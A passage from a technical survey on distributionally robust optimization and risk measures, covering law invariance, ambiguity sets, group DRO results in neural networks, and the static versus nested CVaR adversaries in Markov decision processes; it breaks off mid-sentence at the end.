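Distributionally robust optimization can handle sources with different degrees of doubt, although Shen and colleagues write that it cannot. Their own examples are worst cases over ambiguity sets. Another example is Duchi and colleagues' adversary from the section on CVaR, who can reweight only the clinics. For losses that depend only on the clinic, this worst case is ordinary CVaR and so law-invariant, even though the clinic is the source under suspicion. Partial law invariance therefore does not prove that anyone trusts the source, and one has to check what the set allows the adversary to change.

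A risk measure can be law-invariant for each source of risk separately without being law-invariant for their combination. For the ten machines of earlier sections, a firm may know each machine's breakdown rate well but not how often breakdowns coincide. Its measure can then depend only on the loss distribution for each machine, yet rate the combined loss as riskier because all ten might fail together.

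*Scenario-based* law invariance starts from a list of models instead of a trusted source. *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) applies it to financial products, requiring two losses to get the same rating only if they have the same distribution under every model on the list. If the valve fails with probability 1/3 under a second model and the die stays fair, the two no longer have to count as equally risky. Shen and colleagues prove that a scenario-based measure is also law-invariant for any source independent of the likelihood ratios between the models and P, such as the die here.

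Both relaxations require someone to say in advance what is trustworthy, and a mistake there goes unprotected. If the die is in fact loaded and shows a six a third of the time, its expected loss is 20, twice the reported risk. Giving up law invariance also complicates computation. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) argues that measures without it are harder to interpret and to work with when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the risk then depends on which transition probabilities occur and not only on their distribution. (Measures applied afresh at every step usually lose law invariance for the total loss anyway, as a later section explains.)

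### Recovering P from reported risks

An outsider, such as a bank regulator, may see the risk figures but not the model behind them. *Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals* (Liebrich and Wang, 2025) shows how to recover P from these figures. Suppose the bank uses CVaR at α = 0.1 on a space without atoms. A loss of 1 on a small event then has a CVaR of ten times the event's probability. If the regulator cuts the space into small events and adds up their reported risks, the total is 10. If the risks for the pieces of some event B add up to 2, the regulator can infer, without knowing α, that B has probability 2/10 under the bank's model.

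For other risk measures, Liebrich and Wang look for the smallest measure that lies above every member of the ambiguity set. For half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1, this bound is 5.5 times P. Whenever the bound exists and ρ is law-invariant under a distribution without atoms, the bound must be a multiple of that distribution. A bound of zero does not identify P, and this happens with value-at-risk until they modify the method. If the bound is a non-zero multiple of some distribution without atoms, that distribution is the only possible P. The regulator can test it by looking for two losses that have the same distribution under it but to which the bank assigns different risks. The results assume that the regulator can ask for the risk of any loss, and Liebrich and Wang give no algorithm for finding and testing P from a limited number of risk figures.

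## Setting the ambiguity set from data

When a user starts with a risk measure, its formula and the chosen level of caution determine the ambiguity set. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), an analyst first builds a set meant to contain the unknown true distribution, and the risk measure follows from that set. A firm that uses CVaR at α = 0.1 guards against likelihood ratios of up to ten whether it has 20 records or 20 million, because its level of caution doesn't depend on the amount of data. An analyst who doubts only the estimate needs a much smaller set with 20 million records than with 20. Kuhn and colleagues note that if P approaches the true distribution and the size of the set falls to zero, the robust problem eventually becomes the ordinary one.

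### Reweighting records, fixing moments, moving probability

The usual reference distribution is the empirical one, which gives each of n records probability 1/n. A φ-divergence ball around it lets the adversary reweight the records. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) points out that the adversary picks the weights after seeing the losses. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) explains that with KL divergence, every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on the observed points.

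A moment set contains every distribution with given moments, such as a particular mean and variance. Scarf's newsvendor problem used such a set. Kuhn and colleagues object that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set retains implausible distributions that ample data would exclude.

A Wasserstein ball contains the distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn P into Q. The analyst must first choose a distance between outcomes. For image classification, *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) sets the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so the adversary can alter a picture but not relabel it.

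To see the difference, suppose an insurer must pay the part of any loss that exceeds 100. Its recorded losses match the table in the opening section (0, 1, 10 and 100, with mean 6.8 and standard deviation 21.66), so none exceeds 100.

| Ambiguity set | Admits outcomes never observed | Law-invariant under P | Worst expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL or chi-square ball, any radius | no | yes | 0 |
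| all distributions with this mean and variance | yes | no | 1.24 |
| Wasserstein ball of radius 1 | yes | no | 1 |

In the moment set, the worst distribution has a loss of 195.7 with probability 1.3% and a loss of 4.3 otherwise. Its mean and variance are right, but it gives zero probability to a loss of 0, which occurs in half the records. In the Wasserstein ball, the adversary moves the 5% probability from a loss of 100 to a loss of 120, an average movement of 0.05 × 20 = 1.

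The middle two columns of the table are connected. Under P, the insurer's payment is certain to be 0, so it has the same distribution as no payment, and a law-invariant measure must give it a risk of 0. The same argument applies to any set containing a distribution that gives positive probability to an event with probability 0 under P, so such a set is never law-invariant under P.

When an ambiguity set only reweights observed outcomes, the resulting decisions can be sensitive to small changes in those outcomes. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, chose portfolios of ten assets using 300 past monthly returns. Their sets included the CVaR set, whose adversary reweights past months, and one that let the return on each asset lie anywhere within an interval, with a limit on the total fall in returns. On the original data, the CVaR portfolios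 came close to the exact optimum, and the interval portfolios were usually too conservative. They then multiplied every return by a random factor between 0.98 and 1.02. The trade-off between expected return and the probability of a loss became substantially worse for the CVaR portfolios but hardly changed for the interval ones. This was a single random trial, though they call its results typical.

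### The Wasserstein bound: mean plus radius times slope

Suppose the loss changes by at most K for each unit of distance between outcomes (mathematicians call such a loss Lipschitz). Moving a small amount of probability over a distance d then raises the expected loss by at most K · d times that amount. Adding up all the movements gives, for every Q within Wasserstein distance ε of P,

E_Q[X] ≤ E_P[X] + ε · K.

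If late deliveries cost 3 per hour of delay and the average cost on record is 12, a radius of half an hour gives a bound of 13.5. The bound is exact here because longer delays keep adding 3 per hour.

A loss without a maximum slope can have an infinite worst case. If the cost is the square of the delay, the adversary can move a probability of ε/d over a distance d. This stays within the radius ε but adds at least (ε/d) · d² = ε · d to the expected cost, which grows without limit as d increases.

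The bound also shows when robustness leaves a decision unchanged. Suppose a newsvendor loses 1 for each unsold copy and 4 for each copy short, and demand has no upper limit. The steepest slope of the loss in demand is 4 for every order size, so a radius of 2 copies adds exactly 8 to the expected cost of every order, and the best order stays the same. In regression with absolute errors, by contrast, the slope of the loss in the inputs is the size of the coefficient vector, so the robust problem penalizes large coefficients, a standard way to prevent overfitting.

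### Small divergence balls: mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

For a small φ-divergence ball of radius r, write the likelihood ratio as L = 1 + h, where h averages 0 under P.

1. Near 1, φ(1 + h) is approximately φ″(1) · h²/2, where φ″(1) is the curvature of φ at 1. The ball therefore limits the standard deviation of h to about √(2r/φ″(1)).
2. The adversary raises the expected loss by the average of h · X, which is the covariance of h and X. A covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations.
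3. The adversary reaches this limit by making h proportional to X − E_P[X].

The worst expected loss is therefore approximately

E_P[X] + √(2r/φ″(1)) × (standard deviation of X).

The curvature is 1 for KL and 2 for the chi-square divergence, which gives the multiple √r found earlier for chi-square. *Information-Theoretic Generalization* works with the Cressie-Read family, which includes both divergences, and scales every member to have curvature 1. With that scaling the approximation is the same for the whole family, so the choice of divergence hardly matters at small radii. At larger radii it does, as the four-outcome loss shows:

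| KL radius | Mean plus √(2r) standard deviations | Exact worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.77 | 7.80 |
| 0.01 | 9.86 | 10.13 |
| 2.30 | 53.3 | 88.8 |

### What a radius guarantees

Suppose the four-outcome frequencies come from 100 independent records. An analyst can ask for either of two guarantees.

The first is coverage, which requires the ball to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. In large samples, n times the chi-square divergence between the true distribution and the observed frequencies approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of outcomes. It is below 7.81 with 95% probability, so for n = 100 the radius is 7.81/100 = 0.078. The worst expected loss is 6.8 + √0.078 × 21.66 = 12.85.

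The second guarantee is only that the worst case exceeds the true expected loss with 95% probability. A radius of 1.645²/100 = 0.027 achieves this and gives a worst case of 10.36, which is the textbook one-sided confidence limit for a mean. This smaller ball contains the true distribution only about 56% of the time. Its worst case still exceeds the true expected loss 95% of the time because, in most samples where the ball excludes the true distribution, the true expected loss is below the worst case.

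The weaker guarantee applies only to a decision fixed in advance. Its 95% confidence level no longer holds when an optimizer uses the same data to pick the decision from many candidates, because of the optimizer's curse. A ball that contains the true distribution bounds the loss of every decision at once, including the one the optimizer picks.

Coverage is often impossible or takes a lot of data. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives each observed point probability zero, so no KL or chi-square ball around the empirical distribution contains it, whatever the radius. The second guarantee can still hold. A Wasserstein ball can contain a continuous distribution, but in d > 2 dimensions the radius needed for coverage generally shrinks only like n^(−1/d). With ten-dimensional data, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as many records.

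A third use of the radius is to protect against a future change in the distribution. An analyst who expects such a change keeps the radius fixed as records accumulate. For ambiguity sets that combine reweighting with transport, *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) proves that the decision computed from the sample is, with high probability, nearly optimal for the worst case in the set around the distribution that produced the data. The theorem takes the radius as given, and the analyst cannot learn how large the change will be from records that predate it.

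None of these guarantees means that the robust decision will perform better on average. Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare methods by excess loss, the amount by which the chosen decision's true expected loss exceeds the minimum. They prove that without correct additional information, DRO and similar methods cannot reduce the leading term of the expected excess loss, however one tunes the radius, so any gain becomes negligible relative to the excess loss as the sample grows.

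In least-squares regression, a chi-square ball gives a leading-order gain if the errors follow a Laplace distribution but not if they are normal. The reverse holds in regression with absolute errors. The radius that achieves the gain stays roughly constant as the sample grows, whereas the usual advice is to shrink it.

### Robust training that returns the ordinary classifier

Users of a classifier usually care about its error rate. The loss is then 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the error rate determines the loss's whole distribution. The worst-case expected loss over a φ-divergence ball is law-invariant, so it depends only on the error rate. With a chi-square radius of 0.5, an error rate of 5% becomes 20.4% in the worst case, and 10% becomes 31.2%. The robust objective and CVaR both rank classifiers as the ordinary objective does, except that they don't separate classifiers whose worst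 case is 100%.

Hu, Niu and colleagues proved this result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) and extended it to training. Training requires a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as cross-entropy, which also depends on how strongly the classifier favours the right class. They show for common substitutes that if the training distribution is known and the classifier can be any function, some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution. For limited models with a single numerical output, they show that any solution at which robust training can settle is also one at which ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

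One proposed remedy is to let the adversary reweight only whole groups, such as classes. With a chi-square ball of moderate radius δ, the worst-case error is then the overall error plus √δ times the standard deviation of the error rates across groups. The robust objective can therefore distinguish between classifiers with the same overall error. For example, with two equally large groups and δ = 0.5, a classifier with error rates of 2% and 18% has a worst-case error of 15.7%, while one with an error rate of 10% in both groups has a worst-case error of 10%.

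Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL ball of radius 0.5 and averaging over 50 random splits. The table gives three of the results that used classes as groups. All figures are error rates on held-out data, in percent, and the last three columns give the worst-case error over reweightings of the classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | φ-ball | Group ball | Ordinary, worst case | φ-ball, worst case | Group ball, worst case |
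|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

The φ-ball gave little or no protection on these datasets and made results worse on satimage, where the group ball did not help either. Its largest gain was on a small dataset of blood donors, where the worst case fell from 62.3% to 53.5%, but the standard deviation across splits was 10.6 points.

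A Wasserstein ball avoids the first part of this problem. A classifier's worst-case error over the ball depends on how far each input lies from one that it gets wrong, so two classifiers with the same error rate can have different worst-case errors. Le and colleagues tested an image classifier with 84.6% accuracy. The strongest attack they tried reduced this to 55.5% when no pixel could change by more than 8/255 of its range. When that limit applied only to the average change across images, accuracy fell to 12.9%.

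The substitute loss remains a problem. Le and colleagues prove that minimising the worst-case cross-entropy can favour a classifier with almost no robust accuracy over one with perfect robust accuracy. Suppose there are ten classes, the data all belong to one of them, and two classifiers give scores that ignore the input, so changing the input affects neither. The first gives all classes nearly equal scores, with the right one slightly ahead, so it is always correct but has a cross-entropy of about log 10 = 2.30. The second splits its confidence between the right class and one wrong class, with the wrong one slightly ahead, so it is always wrong but has a cross-entropy of about log 2 = 0.69. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained networks in which the one with the lower worst-case cross-entropy had the lower robust accuracy.

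### Group DRO in networks that fit their training data

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used an ambiguity set of all mixtures of predefined groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, so group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-off group. The set is not law-invariant, because it matters which group a loss falls on.

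Their groups targeted misleading shortcuts. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The other datasets were CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the rare group is blond men, and MultiNLI, where a network judges whether one sentence contradicts another and can rely on words such as "never". The table gives test accuracy in the worst group, in percent:

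| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| ordinary, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. A network whose training loss is close to zero in every group is nearly optimal for both objectives, which leaves little for group DRO to improve. Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 17 points, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the result as no improvement.

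A strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, so the network has to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. Comparing group DRO with ordinary training under the same restriction overstates the benefit of group DRO, because the restriction makes ordinary training perform worse. Early-stopped group DRO gains 26, 47 and 12 points over the best ordinary network in the table. Its average accuracy is 1 to 4 points lower than that of ordinary training under standard settings.

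The test data were within the set in the sense that they came from the same groups. However, the adversary worked with each group's training examples, and the smallest Waterbirds group had only 56 images, too few to represent it well. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in that group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group.

Later work explains why weights matter early in training but not at the end. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Ordinary training separated the common digits by step 40 but began to separate the rare ones from each other only at step 183. With higher weights on the rare digits, the network learned all the distinctions by about step 70.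 In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training end at the same solution. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves a related result for a class of large networks. If training converges, it approaches a solution with the widest possible margin between classes, and positive weights on the examples do not change which margin is the widest.

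Results in practice are mixed. *Contextures* (2025) reports a large study in which reweighting was no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. The researchers attributed earlier successes to poorly tuned baselines. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and other corrections with only 8 training images and 2 validation images in each rare group. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO. With so few validation images, Delzer and Bender could not reliably choose settings such as penalty strength.

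Weights have more effect when the model cannot fit everything. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only a network's last layer, where the number of adjustable parameters can be close to the number of examples. In reinforcement learning, a language model keeps failing some problems throughout training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them and gives more weight to groups with high losses. For models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% relative to standard training. These gains are in overall accuracy and do not measure how the models would perform on a different mix of problems.

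*STaR-DRO* (2026) reports each group's losses for a 70-billion-parameter language model. Group DRO reduced validation losses compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a variant that puts extra weight only on groups with excess loss reduced them by a further 34.4% on average.

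## Identifying the adversary in multi-step decisions

A decision-maker who faces losses over many steps can apply a risk measure once, to the total loss of a trajectory (static risk), or at every step, to the next loss plus the risk of everything that follows (nested risk). The two have different adversaries, so they protect against different errors in the transition probabilities.

An example with two fair coin tosses is enough to tell them apart. A process starts with one toss, moves to a single middle state that doesn't record the result, and ends with a second toss. Each head adds 1 to the loss. The total loss is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4.

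At α = 1/2, static CVaR averages the worst half of this distribution, which consists of the loss of 2 and half the probability of the loss of 1, and gives 1.5. Nested CVaR works backwards from the second toss, whose CVaR in the middle state is 1. Adding the loss from the first toss gives 2 after a head and 1 after a tail, and the CVaR of these values is 2. The nested adversary doubles the probability of a head at each toss, which makes two heads certain, although their probability under P is 1/4.

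### The rectangular adversary of nested risk

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that minimising nested CVaR gives the same optimal action in every state as solving a robust MDP in which an adversary can multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α. The ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses separately at each state and action, with no budget shared between them.

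The proof compares the two Bellman equations, which express the value v(s) of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. With c(s, a) for the immediate cost, the robust version is

v(s) = the smallest value, over actions a, of c(s, a) + the largest value of Σ q(s′) v(s′),

where q can be any distribution with q(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a)/α. By the dual form of CVaR, the inner maximum is the CVaR of v(s′) under P, which is the recursion that defines nested CVaR. A planner can therefore solve either problem by working backwards from the last step.

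Osogami extends the same argument to weighted averages of CVaR. In this case, the adversary can assign a total probability of up to g(t) to any group of next states with modelled probability t, where g is a concave function. For half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1, g(t) is 0.5t + 0.5 min(10t, 1). In Grand-Clément's general rule for a fixed policy, the adversary's set at each step is the ambiguity set of whichever coherent measure the decision-maker applies at that step. For nested EVaR, this set is a KL ball of radius log(1/α) around the modelled transition probabilities.

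When immediate costs are random, Osogami lets the adversary reweight the cost and the next state separately, each up to the cap. This corresponds to adding the risk of the cost to the risk of the next state's value. A single CVaR of the cost plus the next state's value can give a lower value. For example, if one coin decides the cost and the other decides the next state within the same step, the separate caps give 2 at α = 1/2, while the CVaR of the sum is 1.5.

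### The shared budget of static CVaR

For static CVaR, the adversary chooses a distribution Q over whole trajectories, with a likelihood ratio of at most 1/α. Grand-Clément turns this into a choice of transition probabilities with the chain rule, which factors any Q into the probability of each next state given the history so far. For a fixed deterministic policy, the constraint becomes

the product over all steps of Q(next state | history) / P(next state | current state, action) ≤ 1/α, for every trajectory.

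This set is not rectangular, because the constraint links the adversary's choices at different states. The adversary's probabilities may also depend on the whole history, even though the model's depend only on the current state and action.

At α = 3/4 the coins show why the history matters. The cap is 4/3, and static CVaR is (0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1)/0.75 = 4/3. The only distribution that reaches this value gives probability 1/3 to each sequence with at least one head and none to two tails. Step by step, the adversary does the following:

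| First toss | Its probability under Q | Its likelihood ratio | Probability of a second head | Likelihood ratio of a second head | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| head | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| tail | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |

After a first head the adversary has used up the budget and must leave the second coin fair. After a first tail, the ratio of 2/3 leaves room to double the probability of a head. Chow and colleagues describe this with a recursion that they take from Pflug and Pichler: after a step with likelihood ratio ξ, the rest of the loss counts at tail fraction αξ. Here the tail fraction becomes 1 after a head and 1/2 after a tail. (Chow and colleagues build a planning algorithm on this recursion, which the next section examines.)

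### Proposition 1 and the missing memory

Chow and colleagues state the equivalence mentioned in the opening section as their Proposition 1. It equates static CVaR with the worst expected cost when the adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step and the product of the multipliers never exceeds 1/α. As they word it, the cost follows a Markov chain and each multiplier depends only on the step, the current state and the next state, so the adversary has no memory.

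In the coin example, an adversary without memory must choose one probability q of a second head, whatever the first toss was. Let p be the probability of a first head. At α = 3/4 no sequence can have a probability above 1/4 × 4/3 = 1/3, so pq, p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q are each at most 1/3. Adding the first two gives p ≤ 2/3, and adding the first and third gives q ≤ 2/3. The expected number of heads is p + q. If p is below 1/2, this sum is less than 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6. If p is between 1/2 and 2/3, the sum is at most p + 1/(3p), because pq ≤ 1/3. This bound is largest at the two ends of the range, where it equals 7/6. The adversary's maximum is therefore 7/6, while static CVaR is 4/3.

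Proposition 1 is therefore false as worded. The proof is right that a product of memoryless multipliers is a likelihood ratio on trajectories, with values up to 1/α and an average of 1. It then replaces the maximum over such products with the maximum over all likelihood ratios under the cap. Some of these ratios, like the one in the table, are not such products, so this step shows only that the memoryless worst case is at most the CVaR. Chow and colleagues discount later costs, but the gap remains for any discount factor close enough to 1.

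The proposition becomes correct if the multipliers can depend on the history, and Grand-Clément states it in that form. The adversary doesn't need the full history, since the worst likelihood ratio for CVaR depends only on the total loss. If the policy depends only on the current state and the step number, adding the loss so far to the state is enough. The original wording is then correct for the enlarged MDP.

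We would have missed the error by checking only α = 1/2. At that level, an adversary without memory can make the first head certain and leave the second coin fair, which gives 1.5, the same as static CVaR.

Despite the error, static CVaR is still an upper bound on the expected cost under every memoryless adversary within the budget, including one that replaces the model's transition table with a different fixed table. But CVaR may exceed the highest expected cost that any of these adversaries can cause, so a system that minimises it can give up performance to guard against errors that no fixed table could produce.

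A reviewer of the paper asked whether a limit on the product of errors has any realistic interpretation. Chow and colleagues replied by citing earlier work by Shie Mannor and co-workers, in which independent errors at each step add up to a bounded total with high probability. Chow's group conceded that connecting their own budget to a statistical model of error needed further work.

That earlier work led to a model named "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", in which the adversary may depart from the modelled transitions at most k times along a trajectory. Grand-Clément shows that a planner can handle this limit by including the number of departures so far in the state. The planner must then know when a departure has occurred, but it cannot tell this from the next state alone.

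### Which adversary is more cautious

At the same α, Chow and colleagues' adversary can be more conservative than the rectangular one, which can choose the worst case at every step, although they call theirs much less conservative. Suppose the loss is 1 if at least one coin shows a head, and the state now records the first toss. This loss has probability 3/4, so static CVaR at α = 3/4 is 1. Nested CVaR gives 2/3 after a first tail and 1 after a first head, and the CVaR of those two values is 8/9.

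Neither the static set nor the rectangular set contains the other, but nested CVaR is lower here because its cap of 4/3 applies to every step. To rule out two tails, the adversary must double the probability of a head after a first tail. This is possible in the static set because the first tail has a ratio below 1, but the rectangular set limits the increase to a factor of 4/3.

### Exponential utility and a price at every step

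The entropic measure avoids the conflict between the whole trajectory and its steps. A decision-maker who minimises the expected exponential of the total loss, E_P[exp(βX)], also minimises the entropic risk (1/β) log E_P[exp(βX)], whose adversary pays KL(Q, P)/β. Over a trajectory, the likelihood ratio is a product of one-step ratios, so its logarithm is a sum. Averaging under Q gives

KL over trajectories = the expected sum, under Q, of the KL divergences at each step.

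Osogami uses the corresponding recursion for entropic risk to prove that exponential utility matches a robust MDP in which the adversary is penalized for divergence at each step. Total divergence has no limit, and the penalty rate doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The adversary can therefore decide step by step, and static and nested risk coincide. With β = 1, each toss has the entropic risk of 0.62 found earlier, and the total is 1.24 whether the risk is calculated statically or by nesting.

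The penalty printed in Osogami's paper multiplies the divergence by the risk parameter when it should divide by it, and the underlying identity takes the expected loss under P when it should use Q. The paper also uses α as a confidence level in one definition of CVaR and as a tail fraction in the next.

With discounting, a recursion matches the entropic risk of the total only if the planner discounts each loss before measuring its risk. If discounting reduces the loss from a second head to 0.5, the entropic risk of the total with β = 1 is 0.90. A recursion that computes the second toss's risk at full size and then halves it gives 0.93, because entropic risk does not scale in proportion to the loss.

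Static EVaR lies between these cases. Its adversary must keep the expected sum of the KL divergences along the trajectory at or below log(1/α). The steps share this budget, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. Yet the worst distribution is an exponential tilt, which factors over the steps when the loss is additive. If the policy is memoryless, the adversary's choice at each step depends only on the state and the step number.

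| Objective | Limit on the adversary | Two coins, α = 1/2 | Two coins, α = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| static CVaR | product of ratios at most 1/α along every trajectory | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| static EVaR | expected sum of KL divergences at most log(1/α) | 1.78 | 1.52 |
| nested CVaR | ratio at most 1/α at each step | 2 | 1.33 |
| nested EVaR | KL divergence at most log(1/α) at each step | 2 | 1.72 |

Static and nested CVaR happen to agree at α = 3/4 for this loss. The nested adversary gives two heads a probability of 4/9, but the static cap allows at most 1/3.

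### When a plan changes on the way

Static CVaR can lead a decision-maker to abandon a sensible plan halfway. Suppose they use α = 1/2 and, after the first toss, can pay 0.6 to avoid the second.

At the start, always tossing the second coin has a CVaR of 1.5. Always paying gives a total of 1.6 after a head and 0.6 after a tail, so its CVaR is 1.6, and tossing looks better. After the first toss, a decision-maker who recalculates CVaR gets 1 for the second toss, so paying 0.6 looks better whichever way the first coin fell. Someone who follows both calculations plans to toss but then pays, which they had judged worse at the start.

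The adversary's budget explains the reversal. In the calculation from the start, the adversary uses its entire budget to make the first head certain, so the second toss counts at its mean of 0.5, which is less than the fee. In the new calculation at the middle state, the adversary has a new budget.

A risk measure is time-consistent if a loss that is riskier than another tomorrow in every case is at least as risky today. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that this is equivalent to today's risk staying the same when the rest of the loss is replaced by its risk as measured tomorrow. Nested CVaR meets this condition by construction. At the start, it assigns a risk of 1.6 to paying and 2 to tossing. It also gives paying the lower risk in the middle state, so a planner can work one step at a time.

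A drawback of nested CVaR is that the distribution of the total loss no longer determines the risk. At α = 1/2, nested CVaR is 1.5 if both coins land in the same step and 2 if they land in separate steps, even though the total loss has the same distribution in both cases. A list of past totals is therefore enough to estimate static CVaR but not nested CVaR.

Grand-Clément describes this as dependence on when rewards arrive, but more exactly it depends on when the decision-maker learns about them. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that if losses are in discounted units and a sure loss adds exactly its own amount to the risk, moving a payment to another date doesn't change the risk as long as the decision-maker still learns about the payment at the same time. If the decision-maker sees the first coin at once but pays for both heads at the end, nested CVaR is still 2.

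### Only entropic risk satisfies both conditions

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that the entropic family contains the only risk measures that are time-consistent and depend only on the distribution of the total loss. They assume that the measure is monotone and translation invariant, that a loss of zero has zero risk, and that every step brings fresh continuous randomness. They also require the measure to be "relevant", which means that a loss that is never negative and has some probability of being positive must have positive risk.

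Here β can be any real number or infinity. A negative β describes someone who seeks risk, β = 0 gives the mean, and infinite β gives the largest possible loss. The measure is convex when β is at least 0, but coherent only when β is 0 or infinite, because it is not positively homogeneous at any other β. CVaR at any α strictly between 0 and 1 therefore cannot be both time-consistent and law-invariant.

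Kupper and Schachermayer's proof uses infinitely many steps, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two are enough.

1. Take a later gamble that is independent of everything known after the first step. Its risk at that point must be a constant. If it were higher in some circumstances than in others, one could construct two losses with the same distribution and different risks today.
2. Let the first step select one of several such gambles. By time consistency, replacing each gamble with its risk leaves the overall risk unchanged. By law invariance, the same holds for any mixture of distributions.
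3. A classical theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti covers rules that allow this replacement. Apart from the largest loss, each has the form u⁻¹(E_P[u(X)]) for some continuous, strictly monotone function u.
4. Adding c to every loss must add c to the risk. Only linear and exponential functions u have this property, and they give the mean and entropic risk.

CVaR fails at the second step because replacing the second toss with its CVaR of 1 raises the static CVaR of the two coins from 1.5 to 2.

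The condition on randomness matters for applications because an MDP with finitely many states may not satisfy it. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* reports the corresponding result for finite scenario trees, where nesting law-invariant coherent measures can give a law-invariant measure only for the mean or the largest loss. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for shortfall risk, the smallest sure payment that brings the expected value of a chosen loss function down to a set limit. Time consistency requires that loss function to be linear or exponential.

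According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), even entropic risk, applied to the remaining loss at each date, is time-consistent only if the risk-aversion parameter β stays constant.

Nested measures keep a weaker form of law invariance, which Beiglböck and colleagues call adapted law invariance. Under this property, the risk depends only on the distribution of the loss together with how information about it arrives. They prove that, under the Fatou property, the relevant time-consistent measures of this kind are exactly those that apply a law-invariant measure at each step. In the coherent case, each step has its own Kusuoka representation, whose CVaR weightings may differ from step to step.

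### The set moves with the policy

An ordinary robust MDP fixes its set of possible transition tables before anyone chooses a policy. The adversary corresponding to a risk measure instead reweights the trajectories that a particular policy produces under the model. Grand-Clément therefore derives the matches between risk measures and robust MDPs for a fixed policy, and does not address how to find the best policy.

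For nested risk and deterministic policies, this makes little difference. The adversary's options depend only on the current state and action, so they can be listed in advance for every action and combined into one rectangular set. This is why Osogami's Bellman equation can include the choice of action.

With static CVaR, the same model error may be inside the uncertainty set for one policy and outside it for another. Suppose a delivery robot's model gives a 1% chance of delay at each crossing of a bridge, and the true chance is 2%. At α = 1/2, the set allows likelihood ratios of up to 2. If a route crosses the bridge once, the ratio never exceeds 2, so the true distribution is in the set. If it crosses twice, two delays are four times as likely as modelled, so the true distribution is outside the set. Errors about the bridge don't affect a route that avoids it.

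If the policy is random, the adversary can also reweight the agent's own choices. For example, an agent might choose with equal probability between an action that always costs 0 and one that always costs 1. Its CVaR at α = 1/2 is 1, because the adversary makes the costly action certain. The costs do not depend on transitions, so no error in the transition table could raise the expected cost above 0.5.

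## Computing a CVaR policy without a false guarantee

A planner can use a step-by-step recursion to calculate the static CVaR of a fixed policy, but the recursion can give a wrong answer when the planner also uses it to choose the actions. Between 2015 and 2023, many papers used it this way, relying on a flawed proof of optimality. A sound method adds the loss so far to the state, which requires more computation.

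### A recursion that works for a fixed policy

In Pflug and Pichler's recursion from the previous section, today's CVaR is a worst-case average of tomorrow's CVaRs at changed tail fractions. For a fixed policy, the CVaR of the loss X at tail fraction α equals

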